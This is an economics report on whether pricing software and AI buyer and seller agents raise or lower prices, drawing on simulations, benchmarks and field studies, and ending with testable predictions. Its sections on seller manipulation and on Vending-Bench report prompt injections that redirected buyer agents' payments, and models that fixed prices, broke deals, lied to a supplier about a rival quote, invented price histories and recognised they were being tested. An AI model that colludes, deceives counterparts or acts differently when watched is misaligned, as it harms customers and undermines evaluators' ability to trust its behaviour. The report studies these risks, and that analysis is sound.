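Field studies of pricing software take customers' response to prices as given, but a buyer agent can change it. In Wu and Zeevi's two-seller market, each seller's sales equal 2.5, minus 0.6 times its own price, minus 0.4 times the amount by which its price exceeds its rival's. The 0.4 measures how readily customers switch sellers, so it would be higher if buyer agents compared every offer and lower if they took the first one.

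| How readily customers switch | Competitive price | Joint-profit price | Gain from undercutting the joint-profit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.92 | 2.08 | 0.6% |
| 0.4 (original market) | 1.56 | 2.08 | 7% |
| 1.6 | 0.89 | 2.08 | 48% |

If agents made customers four times as ready to switch, the competitive price would fall by 43% and undercutting would become much more tempting. But sellers would also gain more from coordinating, because joint-profit pricing would earn them 48% more than competition, compared with 7% in the original market. If undercutting returned both sellers to the competitive price permanently, the discount factor they need to sustain the high price would rise only from 0.52 to 0.60, which patient sellers with fast software would easily exceed. Buyer agents that compare offers would therefore help customers a lot if sellers compete, but wouldn't necessarily stop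 collusion.

Magentic Marketplace provides evidence that agents can compare offers well. Each customer wanted either one to three dishes from a Mexican restaurant or one to three jobs from a contractor, plus one or two extras such as outdoor seating. The agent had to ask businesses about details that weren't in the search results. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items if it met all the customer's requirements, and nothing otherwise. On an order with an average price of $20, a customer who pays $18 at a suitable restaurant gains $22, while one who pays $12 at an unsuitable restaurant loses $12.

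GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents came very close to the best possible result when they were given the three best-matching businesses. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, but the leading commercial models still beat a rule that ignores the extras and buys from the cheapest business with the right menu.

The same trial also provides the best evidence that agents don't compare proposals. Depending on the model, they accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4.1 in the contractor market came closest to weighing the alternatives, but it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. If customers' agents behave like this, a seller gains more by answering quickly than by cutting its price.

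However, a customer loses nothing by taking the first proposal if the others are no better. Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses in a companion test of whether listing order mattered. If the proposals were also that similar, the agents' choice of the first one doesn't show that they would pass up a much cheaper offer that arrived a few seconds later.

Tests with longer search lists give stronger evidence that agents choose badly. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses, while Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and all these models are now at least a year old, so current agents may search more carefully. Visa's shopping test is newer, but it measured whether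 products suited the shopper, not whether agents found a low price.

### Sellers and platforms that exploit the same biases

Sellers can also try to manipulate an agent through their business descriptions. Bansal and colleagues added false claims to some descriptions, such as awards, glowing reviews or warnings that rival restaurants had poisoned people. Other descriptions contained a prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to the business with the injected instruction, and the small models were also swayed by fake awards and reviews.

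Affonso (2026) describes a possible market failure called "vertical tacit collusion". A platform controls which offers an agent sees first, and sellers control the descriptions. Both can learn by trial and error what makes agents buy. Each one's manipulation makes the other's more profitable, and they don't need to communicate for this to happen.

Suppose an agent chooses more or less at random among ten similar air fryers, one of which costs $20 more than the others. Suppose also that being listed first makes an offer three times as likely to be chosen as each of the others, and that a well-written description has the same effect. If the two effects multiply, an offer with both advantages is nine times as likely to be chosen as an offer with neither.

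| What favours the expensive air fryer | Chance that the agent buys it | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $2 |
| First place, or the description | 25% | $5 |
| Both | 50% | $10 |

If the two effects simply added up, the average overpayment would be $8. A platform that takes a percentage of each sale has a reason to list the expensive air fryer first, and a stronger reason if its description is effective. The seller gains more from improving the description when the product is already listed first, and the platform and seller may each notice only that their revenue has risen.

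Harrington's definition of collusion would not cover a platform promoting a seller that has learned to sway agents, because nobody punishes anyone for cutting a price. A conduct test would also miss it, because the platform and the seller aren't competitors. The remedy would differ too, since more sellers wouldn't necessarily help customers if the platform kept promoting whichever one had learned to sway agents.

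How serious this becomes depends on which biases persist. In Magentic Marketplace, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among identical businesses, whatever order the platform listed them in. A platform would gain little by reordering a list for these better models. Qwen3-4B favoured the third business listed, choosing it 57% of the time among restaurants and 67% among contractors. But every model favoured the first proposal it received, and a platform that carries the messages could decide whose proposal arrives first, much as Amazon decides who gets the Buy Box.

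The company behind the buyer agent may not be neutral either. According to Landymore, Muse is free, and Meta hopes to cover its cost with transaction fees. If the fee is a percentage of the order, Meta earns more when the agent buys something more expensive.

### Sellers that email each other

Sellers in Vending-Bench Arena can propose deals to each other. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street and emailed each other under pseudonyms (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

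*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same run, reports that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it wouldn't report the move because it considered it competitive rather than fraudulent. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify it. Management replied to every message with the same noncommittal line and never intervened.

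The cut reduced Sol's margin on each bottle by only 1.5%. Customers who all leave a machine over one cent behave like buyer agents that compare every offer, and they make an agreement very hard to keep. The agreement might have lasted longer on a real street, where people buy from whichever machine is nearest. With customers this sensitive to price, the competitive price should be close to cost, so $2.15 was probably well above the competitive price.

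Opus 5 broke eleven agreements in the July tests, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechCrunch figures relayed by TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator. Opus also set itself up as a wholesaler and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Such a contract could keep prices up better than a promise, because Opus could stop supplying a competitor that undercut it.

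Whether sellers fix prices varies a lot between models. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other simulations in the same report, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many messages, so it may just have had more opportunities to collude.

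In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among the three models in four games. The models ended with 12% to 27% less money than when each ran a machine without rivals. Lower prices could explain the difference, but sharing customers would reduce their earnings even if prices stayed the same.

These models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that it was in Vending-Bench and recalled details of how the published benchmark models demand, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. A model that treats the test as a game might fix prices when it would not do so in a real shop, or it might behave better because it suspects it is being evaluated. Petersson of Andon Labs argues, in TechFeed's summary, that nobody has established that models can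 distinguish a benchmark from real business the way people distinguish a video game from life.

Agents have fixed prices by message in auctions as well as when running vending machines. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, every model tested used a messaging channel to agree on minimum prices, and some agents took turns at the profitable trades. Their instructions contained no suggestion to do this.

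### Haggling over real goods

Project Deal, a December 2025 trial at Anthropic, produced no cartels, and the agents had little opportunity to form one because nearly every item was different. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got a $100 budget. Their agents then listed items, haggled and closed deals on the office's Slack without asking anyone for approval. In the run where employees exchanged the actual goods, the agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

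Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. Telling the agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

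Deals between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides used Opus. That difference is more than twice the $2.45 difference estimated for the same items, so it probably also reflects differences in what people bought.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as other participants rated theirs, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. If customers can't tell that their agent haggles badly, they have little reason to replace it, and sellers could keep charging them more without coordination. The trial didn't compare agents with people haggling for themselves, so it can't show whether agents raised or lowered prices overall.

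### When rivals can't see the price

Everyone in Project Deal haggled in a shared channel, but in a shop, only the two agents and the people they represent might know the negotiated price. Rivals would then have trouble noticing and punishing a seller that undercut them. In Keppo and colleagues' simulations, prices fell when one of two sellers could not see the other's past prices.

Hidden prices don't guarantee competition, though. In one of Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, a seller learned to stay just below its rival's high price even though it couldn't see that price and learned only from its own profits.

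A seller can also infer a secret discount from its own lost sales. Suppose two sellers normally win half of all requests each, and one secretly offers discounts until the other wins only 40%. After 25 requests, the losing seller would have about 10 orders instead of the expected 12 or 13. It would win that few by chance about one time in five, so it couldn't conclude much. After 100 requests it would have about 40 orders, and a total that low would occur by chance less than 3% of the time. Secret discounts are much harder to detect in a market with a few large contracts than in one with thousands of small orders.

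Buyer agents that ask every seller for a quote would make this inference easier. A seller that receives 100 requests and loses 60 knows that there were buyers, unlike the sellers in Ivaldi and colleagues' hidden-price model. It could also send its own agent to pose as a customer and collect rivals' quotes, which would cost almost nothing. Rivals could respond by giving their best prices only to agents that prove whom they represent. Forter describes systems that already let agents sign their requests.

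The remaining source of information is what customers say about other offers, but agents' claims have proved unreliable. Fable 5 lied to a supplier in Vending-Bench by saying a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Opus 5.5 made up price histories when it bargained. Sellers that believed such claims might start a price war over a discount nobody had offered.

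## Which field findings carry over to agent-run commerce

The table compares eight field studies of pricing software. *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026) describes the Brazilian study, which covers a fuel-pricing service called Aprix. The battery results are from Eschenbaum's *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026).

| Study and market | Software | Adoption observed? | Effect | Explanation best supported |
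|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Ershov, German fuel | Unknown mix of fixed rules and learning | Inferred from prices | Margins up 15%, or almost 40% where all two or three stations adopted | Softer competition between adopters |
| Friberg, Swedish fuel | AI at eight stations | Yes | Margins about 11 öre a litre lower | Unclear, too few stations |
| Oliveira Neto, Brazilian fuel | One provider's daily recommendations | Clients yes, start dates no | Prices 0.3–1.3% higher | Unclear |
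| Musolff, Amazon | Repricers | Yes | Market price down 9.67% after adoption, up 11.4% after resetting with few rivals | Undercutting at first, then rivals following increases |
| Wieting and Sapi, Bol.com | Probably repricers | Inferred from prices | Low with one or many sellers, high with two algorithmic sellers in between | Responsive pricing with one seller, otherwise unclear |
| Brown and MacKay, US allergy medicine | Fast repricing at some retailers | Speed yes, software no | Prices 5.2% higher (simulated) | Unequal repricing speed |
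| Calder-Wang and Kim, US apartments | Two shared providers | By management company | Margin up $25 a month, 1.4% of rent (modelled) | Responsive pricing, plus joint-profit pricing within each program |
| Eschenbaum, Australian batteries | Two shared providers | Provider yes, start dates no | Cost to consumers of A$5.5 million a year | Joint-profit pricing above a 30% provider share |

Aprix's software recommends a daily price to each client petrol station, based on the station's own costs and sales and on competitors' public pump prices. Economists at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, compared client stations with other stations in the same towns from 2015 to 2022. They did not know when each client had signed up, so they treated all of them as clients from early 2020, when Aprix was growing fast. Clients' petrol prices rose by 0.5–0.8% relative to the others'. The economists called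 this increase low and warned that it did not prove the software was the cause.

The Brazilian increase is about the same size as the German one. The German 15% is a share of the margin, and it comes to about 1.3 euro cents a litre, just under 1% of the pump price. The Brazilian estimate may miss part of the effect, because the comparison doesn't capture increases that other stations in the town matched. The pandemic also disrupted fuel demand just as the "after" period began, which could have distorted the estimate.

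In most of the studies, software raised prices little, if at all, when only one competitor used it. Margins at German stations rose only where every station in a small market adopted the software, and rents rose with a program's local share. The Swedish stations that used AI pricing had no large rival using it, and they charged less than others in their chain. Brown and MacKay's result is the exception, because it arises from differences in retailers' technology.

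The evidence is also mixed on whether rivals must use the same software to coordinate prices. Calder-Wang and Kim found joint-profit pricing among users of the same rental pricing program, but not between users of the two different programs. In Sweden, prices were steadiest where neighbouring stations bought their pricing software from different suppliers. The German study can't settle the question because nobody outside the industry knows which stations shared a supplier.

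As a share of what customers pay, the average increase is about 1% or less for German and Brazilian fuel, 1.4% for apartments and 5.2% for allergy medicine. The apartment figure would be about 3% if we used the $53 a month in Calder-Wang and Kim's conference slides. Only the 11.4% increase after resetting on Amazon is much larger. *Between Efficiency and Illegality*, by Ecer and Ekmekci, cites a study by Ge and colleagues (2025) in which airlines' AI adoption was associated with fares 2.5% higher on average. A shopper would find it hard to notice increases of a few percent, and a buyer agent would notice them only if it had a competitive price for comparison.

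### Few local sellers

Prices should be lower in agent-run markets for goods that ship, because a buyer agent ordering a kettle can reach every shop that delivers, while a driver low on fuel may have only two or three stations to choose from. This prediction is fairly strong, since theory, Musolff's resetting results and most of the simulations support it. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, undercutting is more profitable when there are more sellers. A seller in the four-seller market that drops from the joint-profit price to 1.50 raises its profit for that period by about 70%, while undercutting in the two-seller market raises it by only 22%.

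The prediction doesn't extend to fuel, apartments or plumbing, because an agent can't add sellers to a town. It would also fail if agents considered only a few offers. Most models in Microsoft's simulated market contacted only a few businesses, even when choosing from a list of 100. If every buyer agent shortlists the same three shops, each of those shops has only two competitors, no matter how many others exist.

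### Prices that rivals can see

Fuel sellers can see their rivals' prices on signs and in official feeds, and Amazon sellers can see competing offers listed together. Sellers that negotiate through agents can keep each quote private, which should make coordination harder because sellers can't punish discounts they don't see. When Keppo and colleagues stopped one of two sellers from seeing its rival's past prices, prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level. The prediction of lower prices is moderately strong for negotiated sales, but it doesn't yet apply to most agent orders, which are made at posted prices.

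Private quotes can also make ordinary competition tougher. Doane and colleagues give the example of two retailers that start offering discounts by postcode. Each has to match the other in every area, and the average price falls.

Suppose customers live evenly along a road between two shops, and travelling the whole road costs 10 euros. If each shop posts a single price, both charge 10 euros above cost. If they quote each customer separately, the farther shop will cut its price to cost, so the nearer shop can charge above cost only by the amount the customer saves on travel by choosing it. This markup is 10 euros for a customer next door, nothing for one halfway along the road, and 5 euros on average.

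This works only if the customer gets both quotes. A seller that knows it is the only one asked can charge as much as the customer will pay. Ecer and Ekmekci cite Dubé and Misra (2023), who found that algorithmic price discrimination reduced consumer surplus by 23% on average.

Haggling could also make prices visible again. A buyer agent that seeks a better price by proving what a rival has offered also shows the seller what the rival charges. If agents did this routinely, sellers would find it easier to coordinate.

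### Fast reaction

Seller agents could react within minutes, as German fuel-pricing software does, but the effect on prices is uncertain. In Brown and MacKay's model, prices rise when some retailers can change prices faster than others. That increase would disappear if every retailer had an equally fast agent that set a fresh price each time. Punishing price cuts faster could help sellers collude, but in the standard model patient sellers hardly need the extra speed.

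*When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) tests the effects of speed in a simulated market for access to AI models. It varies the age of sellers' data on rivals' prices and how often sellers reprice, then cuts sellers' costs. How older data affected customers did not clearly depend on how often sellers repriced. The paper draws no conclusions about real AI providers.

Sellers may also keep changing prices at different speeds for a while, because shops selling cheap goods might use an expensive model only rarely. Prices will most likely rise slightly while only some sellers have fast agents, then fall once the rest catch up, but this is a weak prediction. It would reverse if the fast agents followed fixed pricing rules instead of choosing each price anew, because sellers that commit to such rules can keep prices high even when all of them are fast.

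### A shared provider with pooled data

Reliance on a shared pricing vendor is the condition that carries over most directly, because many merchants will buy a pricing agent instead of building one. Ecer and Ekmekci cite surveys in which fewer than 30% of executives felt fully prepared to use advanced algorithmic pricing, and many relied on outside vendors. A vendor whose agent sets prices for competing shops and learns from all their sales would be in much the same position as RealPage.

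Prices should then rise with the vendor's share of a local market. This prediction is fairly strong because the apartment and battery studies support it with different methods, although neither could inspect the code. Eschenbaum also tried the conduct test on batteries with the same owner, where joint-profit pricing is expected, and the test detected it.

But a shared program doesn't coordinate prices in every market where it operates. Batteries also earn money by helping keep the grid's frequency stable, and Eschenbaum found no sign of coordination in their offers for that service.

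Rules that separate clients' data could weaken the effect. CADE settled with Aprix's developer in April 2026 (CADE, 2026). Oliveira Neto reports that Aprix must keep clients' data separate, must not require clients to adopt its prices, and must tell CADE when a group of clients reaches 20% of a town's market. That 20% threshold is below the 30% share of battery capacity near the clearing price at which Eschenbaum's effect appears, though shares of fuel and battery markets may not be comparable. But separating the data would not be enough if the program itself aimed to maximise joint profit.

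### Blocked entry

High prices attract new sellers, but a fuel station or an apartment building takes a long time to build. An online shop run by agents could open in days, so high prices should be harder to sustain there. This prediction is moderately strong.

Ecer and Ekmekci suggest that an entrant could use a program that always undercuts competitors by a set percentage, and that regulators could hand out such programs for free. This would probably help less than they expect. Bichler and colleagues found that language-model sellers facing simple undercutting rules soon learned to post a high price for the rule to follow. A program that charges 5% less than a rival at 100 euros will charge 95, even if the item costs 20. Amazon's resetting repricers exploit undercutters in the same way. A second undercutter would help more, because the two would keep undercutting each other.

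Easy entry also depends on the platform. Prices could stay high if a marketplace restricts who sells a brand, as Amazon does, or if buyer agents avoid shops without a long record of reviews.

### Buyers who search little

Shoppers on Amazon typically scan 15 products, and fewer than a quarter reach the middle of the page, according to Knowledge at Wharton. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests AI agents could intensify competition if they search more easily or have better information than people. Zhao and Berman seem to predict the opposite, because their learning programs priced above the competitive level when shoppers compared products and below it when enough shoppers didn't.

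Both can be right, because more comparison lowers the competitive price but may widen the gap between that price and the one sellers charge. In Wu and Zeevi's two-seller market, making customers four times as ready to switch lowers the competitive price from 1.56 to 0.89, while the joint-profit price stays at 2.08. Customers are therefore better off than at the old competitive price unless sellers raise prices more than 56% of the way from the new competitive price to the joint-profit price. In Keppo and colleagues' simulations, which use a different demand formula, two sellers raised prices 73% of the way and four raised them 42%.

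Agents that compare more offers should therefore lower prices where there are several sellers, but perhaps not where there are only two. This prediction is moderately strong, but it would reverse if agents accepted the first suitable proposal. Rankings could also reverse it. Ecer and Ekmekci cite simulations by Qiu and colleagues (2025) in which personalised rankings made searching easier but also helped learning programs keep prices high.

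Better search can also make customers less likely to find good products. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, model a market where information about products comes from customers' searches and feedback. Easier search helps customers in the long run if they examine products as thoroughly as before. More informative search can leave them worse off if the market has only aggregate data on what people inspected and bought.

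### Is a shared model like a shared pricing service?

Sellers that use the same general-purpose language model share its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Clients of a pricing service may also share data and an objective. The field results depend more on some of these three shared elements than on others.

| What competing sellers use | Program or weights | Data | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
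| YieldStar | Shared | Pooled private data | Joint profit fits best |
| LRO | Shared | Less reliance on rivals' private data | Joint profit fits best |
| One battery bidding program | Shared | Unclear | Joint profit fits best above a 30% share |
| One language model, with separate accounts | Shared | Separate | Each seller's own profit |

The apartment and battery results depend mainly on the pricing software's objective, because conduct tests measure that objective. Shared data can make prices move together even if the software maximises only each seller's own profit. Calder-Wang and colleagues are developing a test to separate the effect of shared data on rents from the effect of the objective.

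Using the same model can be enough to make sellers open at the same price. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Sellers can therefore arrive at a common price without communicating, which is normally a hard part of tacit collusion.

But the price was not always profitable. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. Half of the all-DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price. On average, sellers captured 40% of the possible extra profit when they all used the same model and 31% when they used different ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

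How a seller sets up its agent may matter more than which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues got high prices from one set-up and nearly competitive prices from another. In Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment, prices rose when the people designing repricers received ready-made rules or a nudge to avoid price wars. Advice from a language model alone did not raise prices.

A vendor that gives every merchant the same instructions, data feed and update schedule therefore resembles a pricing service more than the developer of the underlying model does. According to Oliveira Neto, Hovenkamp and Schrepel draw a similar legal distinction based on whether the provider has "functional control over implementation", which it can exercise through means such as defaults.

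A general-purpose model could still become more like a pricing service in at least two ways. A developer might train it on the results of many competing merchants and reward it for their total profit, which would build a shared objective into its weights. An agent might also learn that its rivals run the same model and conclude that they will charge whatever it charges. In Wu and Zeevi's market, an agent that reasoned this way would choose 2.08, the joint-profit price, without punishing anyone or sending a message. The agents in *Who Leads and Who Collects* did not know which models their rivals ran, so the experiment doesn't test this second possibility.

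### When six sellers count as one

Suppose ten shops each have 10% of a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares, is 10 × 10², or 1,000. Six of the shops then start using the same language model. If they price as one firm, the index is 60² + 4 × 10², or 4,000, far above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

The second figure applies only if the six shops act jointly. A single owner of all six wouldn't mind one losing a sale to another, so it makes sense to add their shares before squaring. Six independent owners would still care which shop made the sale, even if their software were identical, so the index would stay at 1,000.

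Economists who study investors with stakes in competing firms have a version of the index for cases in between. If each of the six shops puts a weight of *τ* on the others' profits, where *τ* is the conduct parameter, each shop adds *τ* × 10 × 10 for each of the other five. This gives

index = 1,000 + 3,000*τ*.

The index is 1,300 at a weight of 0.1 and passes 1,800 at a weight of about 0.27. An authority therefore needs evidence on conduct before it can treat a model's market share as if it were a seller's market share.

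Eschenbaum has such evidence for batteries. Where the test detected coordination, an average of 2.2 separate owners shared the provider's capacity, and 83% of the profit that a battery appeared to be protecting belonged to other owners. RealPage's purchase of LRO had no significant effect on rents in the following year, which is a reason not to skip this step.

### The case for extrapolating

Fisher (American Antitrust Institute, 2025) argues that vendors sell pricing tools as a way to maximise revenue, and that a tool that lowered prices in all demand conditions could not be profitable. Fisher adds that where real algorithms have lowered prices, the effect was short-lived and higher prices followed.

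The first argument is too strong, since a seller can also profit by cutting a price that was too high or by saving staff time. The second argument is partly a forecast. Musolff's model predicts that prices will fall and then rise, but Amazon prices were still falling 60 days after adoption. However, German margins took about a year to rise, so a trial of seller agents that lasts a few months could easily miss the harm.

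*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay, 2022) offers a better reason to extrapolate. It argues that algorithms can raise prices without collusion because of standard features that large retailers already use. Agents would then not need to learn to punish undercutting, but this depends on whether they commit to a pricing rule. A repricer follows its rule until someone changes it, so rivals can rely on its reactions. An agent that sets each price afresh makes no such commitment, unless its instructions keep leading it to the same answer.

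German stations that adopted pricing software were also fairly close to agent-run sellers. Clark and Ershov report that, according to the developers, a large majority of them let the software run without human intervention.

### The case against extrapolating

Doane and colleagues doubt that learned collusion matters in practice. They say it requires unusually similar algorithms that interact at speeds unlike those of real business decisions, and that it breaks down when firms differ even modestly in patience, data or software. Normann and colleagues found that prices were lower when participants could choose whether to delegate to a program, which also suggests that experiments that force everyone to use one overstate the risk. Collina and colleagues showed in theory that one seller who stops using the algorithm can bring prices down in a large market.

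These objections are stronger for today's markets than for agent-run ones, where thousands of shops might use the same few models, agents can reprice quickly, and fewer people would set prices by hand. The objection that firms differ still applies, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Keppo and colleagues' simulations, differences in patience and data lowered prices, but differences in model size hardly did.

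Doane and colleagues also argue that landlords have little to gain from coordinating because their buildings are nearly full. That is a good reason not to apply the small effect on rents to online shops. A shop can order more kettles when a competitor raises its price, so competition holds prices down more than it does rents, and coordination could raise them further.

### Predictions that could fail

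Each prediction below comes with the data needed to test it. The numerical thresholds are rough judgments based on the field results.

1. **Pooled data.** When a pricing agent that pools clients' data gains 20 percentage points of a local market, its clients' prices will rise by at least 0.5%, with costs held constant. For apartments, the comparable figures were 0.8% and 1.4%. A test needs dated client lists, prices and costs. Fuel could provide an early version. ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* reports the claim that stations delegated their prices to a common algorithm, and the supplier's records should show when each one started. In Brazil, Aprix's notices to CADE will identify the towns where its clients have passed 20%.

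2. **Shared weights.** If shops have separate accounts and instructions, moving onto the same model as their local rivals will change their prices by less than 1%. The best test would come when a developer retires a model and its users have to switch, because they would not have chosen the timing. Researchers would need the developer's billing records and the shops' prices. A larger increase would mean that shared weights matter more than the current evidence suggests.

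3. **Equal speed.** When online retailers that reprice weekly switch to hourly pricing, average prices for the products they share with faster retailers will fall by at least 2%. Brown and MacKay's simulation implies a fall of about 5%. Hourly prices from before and after the switch would be enough for this test. If prices rose instead, the likelier explanations would be fixed rules on both sides or collusion.

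4. **More quotes.** Buyer agents that must collect three quotes will pay at least 3% less for the same item than agents that take the first acceptable one. A marketplace could assign the two instructions at random and compare what the agents paid. If there were no difference, private quotes would be doing little to make sellers compete.

5. **A second undercutter.** Where one seller resets its price and another undercuts it, adding a second undercutter will lower the average price by more than adding another resetter. Marketplace price histories could test this if they were linked to repricer settings, as Musolff's records were.

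6. **Knowing the rival.** Sellers that learn that their rivals run the same model will charge more than identical sellers that don't. Anyone could test this by adding one true sentence to the instructions in *Who Leads and Who Collects* and rerunning the uniform markets, 20 times with the sentence and 20 times without. The prediction fails if average prices are less than 0.05 higher with the sentence.
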